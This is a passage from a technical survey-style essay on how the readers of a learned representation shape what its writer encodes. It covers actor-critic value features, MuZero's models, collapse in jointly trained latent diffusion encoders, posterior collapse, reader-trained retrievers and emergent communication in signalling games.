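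An example from the same work shows why the two networks diverge. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Levels differ in the number, order and specifications of the parts.

The actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The current part gives no information about whether the next is defective, so consecutive states are independent and I(Z; Z′) is zero.

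For an agent that always decides correctly, future reward depends only on how many parts remain. If each correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discount, three remaining parts are worth 3 points whether the current one is good or defective. The most compact feature for the critic is therefore the number of parts remaining. Each count predicts the next, so I(Z; Z′) is high. The count also helps identify the level, because some levels have more parts than others.

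The countdown predicts value perfectly but doesn't show whether to accept the current part. According to Garcin and colleagues, an agent that could see only the countdown would do best to reject every part, which at least avoids ending the episode early. An optimal policy would therefore need more than the critic's best features, even though those features depend on data from such a policy.

A shared trunk with enough capacity could still encode both the countdown and the condition of the part. Garcin and colleagues claim that one representation generally can't be optimal for both heads, but this depends partly on their definition of "optimal", which requires the smallest possible set of internal states. Lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the whole problem, though, since in Procgen separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

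### How a separate critic changes the data

Surprisingly, the separate actor's features held 37% more information about future reward than the shared trunk's (see table), even though the separate actor received no gradient from the value loss.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on the advantages might have led the actor to extract value information, or the critic might have shifted the policy toward situations where the observations contain more of it. To distinguish them, they calculated what share of the value information in the observations reached the actor's features. The share was about the same with a shared trunk (89.3%) and with separate networks (90.1%), while the total in the observations had increased, which favours the second explanation. With uncertainties of 2 to 4 percentage points, the result doesn't rule out a small contribution from the first.

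The critic can have this effect because, unlike an ordinary baseline, it can change the average policy update. The term δ_t includes the critic's prediction for the next observation, which depends on the action. When λ is below 1, errors in that prediction can shift the average update, and the changed policy then collects different data.

Garcin and colleagues tested this influence by giving the critic an extra objective, MICo, that arranges its features by differences in value. In most cases the observations then contained more information about value, and performance generally fell. A probe on the actor would detect the added information but would not show that it came from the data rather than from a gradient.

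### Do value features help the actor?

PPG deliberately puts value information into the actor's features and improves on PPO, while Raileanu and Fergus got better results on unseen levels by keeping the value gradient out. Garcin and colleagues reconcile much of this by splitting value information into two parts:

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)]

I(Z; V | L) is the information the features carry about value within a known level, such as whether an enemy is close. The part in brackets is the information that comes from recognising the level, for example by its background in Ninja. Increasing this part also increases the risk of overfitting.

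PPG's auxiliary phase trains on data from 32 rounds of play at once, so level-specific shortcuts should explain less of the value. When Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data in this phase, performance and value information rose only with large, diverse batches. They conclude that the actor benefits from value information that holds across levels. Consistent with this, applying MICo to the actor usually increased both value and level information and generally lowered performance.

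However, the amount of level information alone doesn't predict performance. PPG's actor captured 75.5% of the level information available in its observations, compared with 52.3% for the actor in separate PPO, even though PPG's auxiliary phase improves performance.

The studies also disagree about plain PPO. Cobbe and colleagues found that separate networks did much worse than a shared one, but Garcin and colleagues found that they did better. The training schedules may explain some of the disagreement. Garcin and colleagues made nine passes over each batch for the separate critic, one for the separate actor and three for the shared network, and Cobbe and colleagues' own results suggest that extra passes mainly help the critic. The two groups also trained their networks for different lengths of time, and neither isolated the cause.

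### One critic for many environments

If the critic benefits from knowing the level and the actor doesn't, a developer can tell the critic which level it is in. Liu, Meng and colleagues did this in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (August 2026), which is about what happens when one critic serves several environments that it can't tell apart.

Let V_z(s) be the true value of a situation s in environment z. A critic that doesn't know z learns the average over environments, V̄(s). The difference, e_z = V_z − V̄, is the value mismatch, and it shifts every advantage in that environment:

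Â_shared = Â_separate + e_z

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions from the same starting point in an easy environment and a hard one. The better action earns a reward of 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 and 0. Once the policy usually takes the better action, the shared critic predicts about 0.6. The advantage then has the wrong sign for the worse action in the easy environment (+0.3) and for the better action in the hard one (−0.4).

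With exact values, these errors cancel in the average update at any given policy. But training updates the policy on individual samples, and each update changes the policy that generates the next sample. For a simplified problem with one decision and the same best action in every environment, Liu and colleagues prove that training reaches the best policy whether the baseline uses environment-specific values or their shared average. After some point, every update with environment-specific values moves toward that policy, whereas the shared average keeps producing some updates away from it if the best action earns different rewards in different environments.

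Their remedy gives the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number identifying the environment. A critic with a separate output for each training level raised the average normalised return by 40.8% on 600 unseen levels of each Procgen game. It beat the shared critic in 14 of the 16 games, although results varied widely between runs. A control experiment with a simulated pole-balancing task supports the explanation. Separate outputs helped when gravity differed between two environments, but not when it was the same or when all the data went through one output.

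In a walking task, giving the critic the environment number improved its predictions, but when the actor also received the number, performance collapsed on both the training terrains and new ones.

### Models built only for predicting value

Some agents also learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate such a model has to be if the agent uses it only to calculate values. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, one step of planning computes the Bellman update

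T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination. If two possible next states differ only in the shape of a passing cloud, and every function in the set gives them the same value, a model can confuse them at no cost.

Adding policies or functions reduces the number of models that qualify, so what a model must encode depends on how many different policies and functions its readers use. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 180 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for 2 independent policies and 5 independent value functions leaves at most 100 free. With 10 independent functions, the model has to match the environment exactly.

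In experiments on small navigation and control tasks, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state. Plans based on the value-equivalent models worked better, especially when the models had little capacity. A model trained to predict everything must use some of its capacity on details that don't affect the plan.

MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, applies a similar idea on a large scale. It has three networks. One turns an observation into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the policy and value from a hidden state. MuZero uses them to search through possible sequences of moves, and it reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without receiving the rules for use in its search. Its main loss adds up the errors over K imagined steps:

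L = Σ (policy error + value error + reward error)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the predicted transitions have no target of their own. This loss does not compare a predicted hidden state with what the agent later observes.

### What MuZero's model contains

This freedom shows up in the hidden states. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted two paths through the same game, one from encoding each real observation and the other from encoding only the first and having the model predict the later states. The paths lay in completely different regions of the hidden space. The same position could have two different codes because no term in the loss required them to match.

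The model also falls short of value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The agents' models predicted rewards accurately over short horizons, but the errors grew with each further step, even for the agent's own policy. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take.

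MuZero's policy normally directs the search toward familiar actions, where the learned model is more accurate. When He and colleagues had the search explore all actions equally, planning with the model failed completely in two of the three environments. The model had learned to make useful predictions for the policies that generated its training data, but its predictions for other policies were poor.

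In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show a further problem with MuZero-type losses, which, as normally used, don't always recover the correct model and value function. They also propose corrections.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state. It recovered the stones on Go and Gomoku boards well but missed the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The hidden states may still have encoded the ball. The agent played Breakout about as well as one without a decoder, which would be hard without tracking the ball, and missing an object of a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction loss.

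The clear Go boards don't show what an ordinary MuZero agent encodes either, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the system, and its gradient also influenced the hidden states. The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength, so it may be possible to make a model's states easier to inspect without greatly reducing its performance.

### Critics in language-model training

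When developers train a language model with PPO, the observation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the prompt plays much the same role as a Procgen level. If a linear value head shares the model's layers, its gradient favours features whose weighted sum predicts expected reward. On prompts that recur during training, one way to predict the reward is to recognise the prompt and encode how often the model has succeeded on it. Such features would help little in answering new prompts.

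A separate critic keeps the value loss's gradient out of the policy network, though the critic's predictions still affect which answers become more likely. The case for sharing a network may also be weaker for language models than in Procgen, because language models already have rich features from pretraining. A game-playing network has to learn to interpret pixels from scratch, and the value loss supplies much of the signal for doing so.

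GRPO has no critic. It estimates each prompt's value by averaging the rewards of a group of sampled answers. Liu and colleagues describe this baseline as specific to the environment, so easy and hard prompts don't share one average. The policy receives no gradient from a value loss, but GRPO also has no critic to detect that an answer went wrong halfway through.

These are inferences from games and simulated control. Cobbe, Raileanu, Garcin, Liu and their colleagues did not train language models in these experiments, so their percentages can't be applied to language models. A direct test would repeat Garcin and colleagues' measurements on language models trained with a shared critic, a separate critic and no critic, using prompts in place of levels.

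Even without a value head, a language model might encode expected reward. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate actor held more value information than a shared trunk, even though the actor received no value gradient. A language model could also use an estimate of its own success to decide whether to recheck an answer. If so, training on the final reward alone could favour encoding that estimate.

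## Encoders trained together with the model that uses their output

A value head predicts rewards, which come from outside the network. Other readers predict the encoder's own output. Training the encoder to lower such a reader's loss can destroy the information the encoder was meant to pass on. This can happen without goals or deception, for example in an image generator.

### Latent diffusion

Many image generators use latent diffusion, which involves three networks. An encoder compresses an image x into a much shorter list of numbers z, called the code or latent. A decoder turns a code back into an image. A diffusion model learns to produce new codes by removing noise. During training, the developer mixes each code with random noise ε,

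z_t = tz + (1 − t)ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean code). The diffusion model receives z_t and t and predicts z − ε, the direction from the noise to the code. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise, follows the predicted direction in small steps and decodes the result.

The encoder's output therefore has two readers, the decoder and the diffusion model. Developers usually train the encoder and decoder first, to reproduce images, then freeze them and train the diffusion model on the codes. The diffusion model then has no influence on the code, which may contain a lot of fine detail that is hard to generate. The obvious way of training all three together fails badly, even though joint training should produce a code that suits both readers.

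### Why the loss favours a trivial code

Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Diffusion As Self-Distillation*, trace the failure to a term in the diffusion loss. Since z − ε equals (z − z_t)/(1 − t), predicting the direction amounts to predicting the clean code. If f is that prediction, the loss at a given z_t is, apart from a weight that depends on t,

E‖f(z_t, t) − z‖² = ‖f(z_t, t) − E[z | z_t]‖² + Var(z | z_t)

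The averages are over all the clean codes that could have produced z_t. The first term on the right is the diffusion model's error, which is zero when the model predicts the average of those codes. The second term is how much those codes vary. The diffusion model can't reduce it, but the encoder can, by giving different images similar codes. If every image gets the same code, the loss can fall to zero and the code carries no information about the image.

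Shrinking the code also lowers the loss. Suppose the code is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation 1. At t = 0.5, the lowest possible error is s²/(1 + s²), which is also the share of the code's variance that the diffusion model can recover. If the encoder reduces s from 1 to 0.1, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, but the share recovered also falls from 50% to about 1%, because the noise is now much larger than the code.

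A decoder could in principle undo the shrinking by multiplying the code by ten. In practice the damage goes further. Wang and Zhang trained a single network to encode, decode and denoise images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tracked the code's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the codes vary. It is calculated from the singular values σ_i of a batch of codes, which measure how far the batch extends along each direction. With p_i = σ_i / Σσ_j,

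effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

A batch spread equally along 16 directions has an effective rank of 16. Training the encoder with the diffusion loss quickly reduced the effective rank to nearly 1, and the network hardly improved at reconstructing images.

In *SpeeDiff*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found the same collapse with separate networks. After 80 passes through ImageNet, naive joint training reached an FID of 33.95, against 13.02 for the usual two-stage training (FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better). When the diffusion model denoised some codes, the error was nearly zero in the codes but large in the decoded images. Each channel of the code had a large constant offset and varied very little around it, so the diffusion model could reach a very low loss, despite the collapse, by predicting nearly the same values every time.

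### Blocking the gradient or tying it to the image

The simplest fix is to put a stop-gradient between the encoder and the diffusion loss. With this change, joint training in the SpeeDiff experiments reached an FID of 14.21. The stop-gradient prevents the collapse but also removes the expected benefit of joint training, because the encoder again learns nothing from the diffusion model.

The code enters the diffusion loss twice, in the noisy input and in the target. Wang and Zhang tried blocking only the gradient through the target. The code's effective rank fell more slowly, but the code still collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the noise in the predicted direction. Drawing on a theory of self-supervised learning, they argue that training is stable only if the predictions have a lower effective rank than the codes, and that noise raises the predictions' rank because it varies in every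 dimension.

The algebra suggests a more direct explanation. To predict z − ε, the model in effect has to subtract z_t, which contains tz. Writing sg for the stop-gradient, the error works out to

[f(z_t, t) − tz − (1 − t)sg(z)] / (1 − t)

The encoder can therefore still influence a share t of the target. On either account, having the model predict the clean code directly should help, with the stop-gradient still on the target. When Wang and Zhang did this, reconstruction improved and the effective rank rose. Their largest finished model reached an FID of 4.25 after 50 passes through the data, but it also learned from image labels and a pretrained vision model, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the change.

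REPA-E, which Leng, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops the diffusion loss from reaching the encoder and instead sends the gradient of an alignment loss back to it through the diffusion model. The alignment loss compares the diffusion model's internal features with those that a pretrained vision model computes from the original image. A code that has lost the image's content can't produce matching features, so a trivial code doesn't lower the alignment loss. In the comparison that Zhang and colleagues compiled, REPA-E had an FID of 3.46 after 80 passes through the training data, against 7.90 for REPA, an earlier method that aligns the diffusion model's features but keeps the encoder frozen.

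SpeeDiff lets the diffusion loss reach the encoder and adds a pixel-space loss. The decoder turns the diffusion model's estimate of the clean code into an image, and the pixel-space loss compares this image with the original. If the code is too small relative to the noise, the image can't be recovered from the estimate and the pixel-space loss rises. The table gives the FID after 80 passes with the diffusion loss blocked from the encoder and with it allowed through. Each row adds one change to the row above.

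| Joint training | Diffusion loss blocked | Diffusion loss reaches encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Basic losses only | 14.21 | 33.95 |
| Pixel feedback added | 11.65 | 5.79 |
| Newer network design added | 7.52 | 3.66 |
| Alignment with a vision model added | 3.47 | 1.69 |

The diffusion gradient more than doubled the FID when used alone, but halved it when added to the pixel feedback. So the diffusion model's signal was useful to the encoder, but only when another loss ruled out the trivial solution.

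The diffusion gradient also made the content of images easier to extract from their codes. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying an image's class rose by 9.45%. When Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new diffusion model on its codes from scratch, the new model reached an FID of 1.73, almost the same as the original's 1.69. The improvement therefore did not depend on the particular diffusion model that had helped to train the encoder.

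### How noise gives the code a scale

Shrinking the code would also make it harder to decode if a fixed amount of noise were added to it first. In *Unified Latents (UL)*, Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08 to every code before decoding. With this noise, joint training was stable and the diffusion model's gradient helped. When they blocked that gradient and used a weak conventional penalty on the code instead, the FID on 512-pixel ImageNet images worsened from 1.54 to 7.80.

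When Heek and colleagues reduced the noise to about 0.007, the code's estimated content fell from 0.059 bits per pixel to 0.008. The diffusion model could not predict such precise codes accurately, so they added more to the loss. Training then lowered the total loss by leaving most of the image to the decoder, and reconstructions became too poor to be useful.

Heek and colleagues also warn that an encoder can store information where the diffusion loss gives it less weight. Developers often discount some noise levels in this loss because this makes the images look better. Fine distinctions between codes matter only when there is little noise, while coarse ones survive a lot of it. An encoder can therefore lower the loss by storing information in the distinctions that matter at the discounted levels. To prevent this, Heek and colleagues use the undiscounted loss while the encoder is learning,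 then freeze the encoder and train a second diffusion model with the usual weights. They give this risk as a reason for their design but don't measure how much information would move. But the incentive is the same as in the earlier example of the overseer who saw only one of two lines, and here it comes from an ordinary engineering choice.

The same conflict occurs with text. In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to convert the internal representations of GPT-2, an older language model, into codes for a diffusion model that generates all the words of a passage in parallel. The reconstruction loss favoured large codes, while the diffusion loss favoured small ones. The researchers scored the output with Mauve, which measures how closely generated texts resemble real ones (100 is best). The score was 0.4 when both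 losses trained the encoder from the start, and 67.0 when the diffusion gradient was phased in over 50,000 steps so that the encoder first learned a code the decoder could read.

Noise in the decoder's input also had a large effect here, and only a narrow range worked well. With other settings fixed, the Mauve score was 0.6 at a standard deviation of 0.1, 89.1 at 3 and 0.4 at 4. At 4, the code would have had to grow to stay readable, but the diffusion loss kept it small. Joint training's best score of 89.1 compares with 34.0 for an encoder of the same design that was trained in advance with the same noise and then frozen.

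*Training Latent Diffusion Models with Interacting Particle Algorithms* (Wang, Kuntz and Akyildiz, 2026) reports no collapse from end-to-end training. On all three of its datasets, end-to-end training did slightly better than a version that blocked the diffusion gradient, with FIDs of 17.55 against 19.07 on photographs of house numbers, 51.60 against 52.96 on CIFAR-10, and 22.86 against 23.19 on faces.

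Their system has no encoder. Each training image has its own code, or several, and training adjusts these numbers directly, adding random noise at every update. The noise comes from the objective, which for each image x is the free energy

F = E_q[log q(z) − log p(x, z)]

Here q is the distribution of the image's codes, and p(x, z) is the probability that the diffusion model and decoder together assign to the image x and its code z. As q narrows toward a single point, log q(z) grows without limit, so the objective keeps each image's codes spread out. The decoder can distinguish two images only if their codes are further apart than this spread. Squeezing the codes of all images together would make the images indistinguishable, much as it would with Heek and colleagues' fixed noise.

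That is probably the main reason the code survived, but there are other differences. Wang and colleagues gave the diffusion loss a weight of at most 0.01 and phased it in over 40,000 steps, which is similar to the warm-up that worked for text. Their images were no more than 64 pixels across, and they caution that the result may not hold at larger scales. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

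### A decoder that doesn't need the code

A code can also become empty because its reader has no use for it. This failure, called posterior collapse, is well known in variational autoencoders, the usual design for the encoder and decoder in latent diffusion. A variational autoencoder minimises

L = E[−log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the decoder reproduces the input x poorly from the code. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for x is from a fixed distribution p(z) that doesn't depend on x. This term penalizes information in the code, and it is zero for all inputs only when they all get the same distribution of codes.

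Bowman and colleagues described the problem for text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). Their decoder predicted each word from the code and the correct previous words. It could predict fairly well from the previous words alone, so it could learn to ignore the code. The second term then fell to zero, and the encoder received little or no gradient that would make the code useful.

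Chen and colleagues explained this in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) by treating L as the length of a message that consists of the code followed by whatever else the decoder needs to recover the text. On average, the code takes up at least as many bits as the information it carries about the text. If the decoder can already model the text perfectly without the code, using the code shortens the rest of the message by at most that number of bits. Including the code therefore can't shorten the message on average, and any inefficiency in the encoder makes the message longer.

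Bowman and colleagues' remedies were to phase in the penalty on information in the code and to hide some of the previous words from the decoder. Hiding words weakens the decoder so that the encoder puts more information in the code. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), the code becomes more informative as the decoder sees fewer of the previous words. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) points out that this approach prevents the developer from using the decoder's full ability.

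Heek and colleagues give the decoder's loss extra weight to guard against posterior collapse, which is still a risk because their decoder is itself a powerful diffusion model. Raising this weight from 1.3 to 2.1 increased the code's content from 0.035 to 0.116 bits per pixel. With this more detailed code, the decoder reconstructed images better (FID fell from 0.79 to 0.27), but a small diffusion model generated worse ones (FID rose from 1.42 to 2.38).

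### Retrievers trained by their readers

Document retrieval is a case where a reader's loss can train a writer to pass on more useful information. Some question-answering systems have a retriever that selects documents and a language model that reads them. Let p(d | x) be the probability that the retriever selects document d for question x, and p(y | x, d) the probability that the language model then gives the correct answer y. The probability of a correct answer is

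p(y | x) = Σ p(d | x) p(y | x, d)

The retriever gives each document a score and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the score of document d is

p(d | x) · [p(y | x, d) / p(y | x) − 1]

Training therefore raises the scores of documents that help the language model more than average and lowers the others. Suppose the retriever selects three documents with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the language model's chances of answering correctly with them are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The overall chance is 0.25, and the gradients for the three scores are −0.30, +0.42 and −0.12. The second document's score rises, although nobody has labelled the document as relevant.

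Google researchers trained a retriever this way in REALM (2020) and faced a problem similar to posterior collapse. If the retriever starts out selecting irrelevant documents, the language model learns to ignore them. Its chance of a correct answer is then the same whichever document it is given, so the bracket in the formula is zero for every document and the retriever stops learning. The researchers avoided this by first training the retriever on a simpler matching task.

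The retriever can't cause the other kind of collapse, in which an encoder makes its output trivially easy to predict. It chooses among existing documents, and the language model has to predict an answer that the retriever doesn't control. Pixel feedback gives SpeeDiff's encoder a similar fixed target, because the encoder can change the code but not the original image.

Even so, the retriever learns to select passages that help this particular language model give the expected answer, and those passages don't always support the answer. A passage that mentions the right name in an unrelated context may raise the model's chance of answering correctly as much as one that contains the evidence.

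## Listeners and the codes that speakers develop

A retriever chooses among existing documents, but the speaker in a signalling game has to develop its own messages. The code it develops depends on what it has to describe, its own design and the listener, so these games are a good way to measure how much a reader affects a writer.

### The Lewis signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meanings by convention, without an earlier language in which to agree on them. In these games, a speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a listener, who sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both receive the same reward, which depends on whether the action suits the state.

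Suppose the states are rain and sun, and the listener decides whether to bring an umbrella. Sending signal 1 for rain and signal 2 for sun works perfectly if the listener responds accordingly, and so does swapping the signals. But the players can also get stuck if the speaker always sends signal 1, because the listener then has no reason to pay attention to it and the speaker has no reason to change.

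In the neural version, the speaker and listener are networks that start with random weights and no list of words. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) calls this the central assumption of research on emergent communication. In a reconstruction game, the listener must identify the speaker's input from the message alone. In a discrimination game, it must pick the right object from several candidates. The messages are usually discrete symbols, so the speaker learns from reward alone, like the networks in RIAL. The listener can often learn by ordinary gradient descent, with the correct object as its target.

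### Two terms in the speaker's loss

Let p(x) be the probability of object x, π(m|x) the probability that the speaker describes it with message m, and ρ(x|m) the probability that the listener then gives to x. In a reconstruction game, both networks minimise

L = −E[log ρ(x|m)]

The ideal listener for a given speaker would apply Bayes' rule:

ρ\*(x|m) = p(x)π(m|x) / Σ p(x′)π(m|x′)

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, split the loss by adding and subtracting log ρ\* inside the average:

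L = −E[log ρ\*(x|m)] + E[log ρ\*(x|m) − log ρ(x|m)]

The first average is the conditional entropy H(X|M), the uncertainty about the object that remains even for an ideal listener. For the second, fix a message m. The objects that could have produced it have probabilities ρ\*(x|m), so averaging the difference of logarithms over them gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the actual listener's probabilities are from the ideal ones. The result is

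L = H(X|M) + E[KL(ρ\*(·|m) ‖ ρ(·|m))]

Rita and colleagues call these the information term and the co-adaptation term. The listener's weights affect only the co-adaptation term, so training the listener can reduce only that term. The speaker's weights affect both, so its training favours messages that are unambiguous and that the current listener interprets well. These two goals can conflict.

For example, take four equally likely objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The speaker can use one message for each object, or just two messages, one for red and one for blue. Suppose the listener already interprets the two colour messages ideally. When it receives one of the four specific messages, however, it gives the right object a probability of only 0.4. The losses, in bits, are:

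| Code | Information term | Co-adaptation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One message per object | 0 | log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.32 | 1.32 |

The speaker does better to leave out the shape, even though it has that information and the messages to convey it. If the listener comes to give the right object a probability above 0.5, the specific messages become the better choice. At a probability of 0.9, their loss is about 0.15 bits.

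The information term is also the same for every unambiguous code. Suppose each message consists of two symbols, each A or B. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, and the information term is zero for all of them. Only 8 of these codes are systematic, with one symbol standing for colour and the other for shape. If training favours a systematic code, the cause must be the listener or the design of the speaker.

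### Which term overfits

Calculating the ideal listener takes too much computation when there are many possible objects, so Rita and colleagues approximated it by freezing the speaker and training a fresh listener on its messages until the listener stopped improving. The fresh listener's loss estimates the information term, and subtracting that loss from the original listener's loss estimates the co-adaptation term. However, the fresh listener measures only the information that a network of its kind can use.

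Each object had six attributes with ten values each, which allows a million different objects. The networks trained on 4,000 of them. Messages had up to ten symbols from an alphabet of ten. The information loss quickly fell to about zero for both training and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. So the speaker's messages for new objects were unambiguous, but the listener that had trained with it couldn't interpret them.

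The speaker should still adapt to the listener. When the researchers removed the co-adaptation term from the speaker's loss, accuracy on new objects fell by 15 percentage points. The problem was that the speaker had adapted to an overfitted listener.

To test this, they reset the listener after every update of the speaker and retrained it for a set number of steps. With fewer than 50 steps, the pair did poorly on all objects. With 50 to 250, accuracy was nearly perfect on both training and new objects. With more than 250, accuracy collapsed on new objects. In another version, they ended each retraining once the listener's performance on separate validation objects stopped improving. The table also gives topographic similarity, a common measure of how systematic a code is, calculated as the rank correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ.

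| How the listener trained | Accuracy on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, alongside the speaker | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Continuously, with the best standard measures against overfitting | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Reset, then stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Reset, then trained for the best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Each accuracy was measured with a fresh listener, so the differences are due to the speaker's code. A likely explanation is that a listener that has memorised the training messages does equally well with a systematic code and an arbitrary one. A listener with less training has to rely on resemblances between messages, which helps only if similar objects have similar messages. Standard measures against overfitting in the speaker did not bring comparable gains.

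The result also held for photographs, especially when there were few training images. With a hundredth of the images, early stopping raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.69 on celebrity photos and from 0.51 to 0.64 on ImageNet. With all the images, the gains were only 0.03 and 0.02. Topographic similarity did not rise with accuracy in these image games, so it is a less reliable guide there.

### Agreement without shared concepts

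Two networks can communicate successfully about photographs without representing what the photographs show. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) showed this in *How agents see things* with a game in which the speaker sees two photographs from different categories and sends one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. The listener sees the same photographs in random order. Both networks receive features from a pretrained image classifier and transform them with their own trainable layers.

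The researchers compared the speaker's and listener's representations by calculating how similar every pair of images was in each network, then correlating the two sets of similarities. They expected both networks to preserve the structure of the classifier's features, which already separate categories well. In the 96 of 100 runs that succeeded, the two networks' representations had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, the correlation between the networks was 0.39, and both stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener).

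Some of the changes look absurd to a person. The similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the speaker's representation. The similarity between a picture of a telephone and one of a cabin in a field rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Networks trained only on photographs still succeeded 95% of the time on pairs of random noise images, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that the symbols expressed some comparison between the two images. With only two candidates, any difference that both networks can detect is enough to identify the target.

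In a harder version, the speaker and listener saw different photographs of the same two categories, which should have made low-level comparisons less useful. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. In those runs, the speaker's and listener's representations correlated at 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the input, and the best run still scored 87% on noise. An observer who knew only that the symbols worked could easily assume they stood for categories such as "beaver".

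Six years later, *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) found the same drift with a newer image model and messages of several symbols. Topographic similarity also correlated at 0.84 with the agreement between the two networks' representations, so a rise in topographic similarity may partly reflect the networks' growing agreement. This weakens one of Rita and colleagues' two measures, though accuracy on new objects also improved.

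Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift by adding a penalty to the loss:

(1 − r_SL) + (1 − r_SI) + (1 − r_LI)

Here r_SL is the correlation between the speaker's and listener's representations, and r_SI and r_LI are their correlations with the input. Including only r_SL would not have helped, because the two networks' representations can stay correlated with each other while both lose their correlation with the images. The full penalty stopped the drift without reducing success in the game, and topographic similarity rose.

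However, the networks did no better on Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. They also continued to do better than chance on noise. The penalty made the networks preserve the structure of the image features, but nothing required the messages to reflect that structure.

### When language changes vision

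The image features in those games were fixed, so the listener could affect only the layers added on top. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) also let the game change the vision networks. Their images showed 64 kinds of object, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. A message had three symbols from an alphabet of four, exactly enough for one message per kind. The listener chose among three images.

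They first measured the influence of vision on language, with the vision networks frozen. They gave a network a colour bias by changing its pretraining labels. For a tiny red cylinder, the correct label got 40% of the target probability, and the other 15 kinds of red object shared the remaining 60%. This made the network's representations of red objects more similar. When the speaker and listener had the same bias, their messages removed 87% of the uncertainty about the favoured attribute, compared with 47% for the other attributes.

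The speaker's bias had more influence than the listener's. On a scale where 1 means the messages fully reveal an attribute, biasing only the speaker gave results that differed from biasing both by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.19 for biasing only the listener. But an ordinary listener, which represented colour much better than shape or size, still led speakers without a colour bias to convey more about colour.

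The researchers then let the vision networks change during the game. An ordinary listener that learned the fixed language of a shape-biased speaker came to represent shape better and colour less strongly. When both networks were learning, each affected the other, but the listener changed more. Vision also improved overall. The correlation between the vision network's similarities and the objects' true similarities rose from 0.44 to an average of 0.52 for listeners that learned a fixed language and 0.54 for listeners that developed one with a partner. It was even higher for speakers.

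Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks drifted away from the input, but vision improved here, partly because Ohmer and colleagues kept training the vision networks to classify objects during the game. Without this second task, biases still passed between the partners, but overall representation no longer improved. The classification loss kept the networks tied to the input, much as pixel feedback did for SpeeDiff's encoder. The game may also have helped, because the speaker and listener could see the same kind of object against different backgrounds, and colour, size and shape were all relevant. Ohmer and colleagues caution that their simulations probably overestimate the effect of language on vision in people, whose vision serves many other purposes.

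### Long messages and impatient listeners

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in neural networks, where the most frequent inputs got the longest messages. Their speaker network had to identify 1,000 inputs, some far more frequent than others, with messages of up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, its messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by frequency. The most efficient possible code would average 2.29, and English words average 3.68 letters by the same measure.

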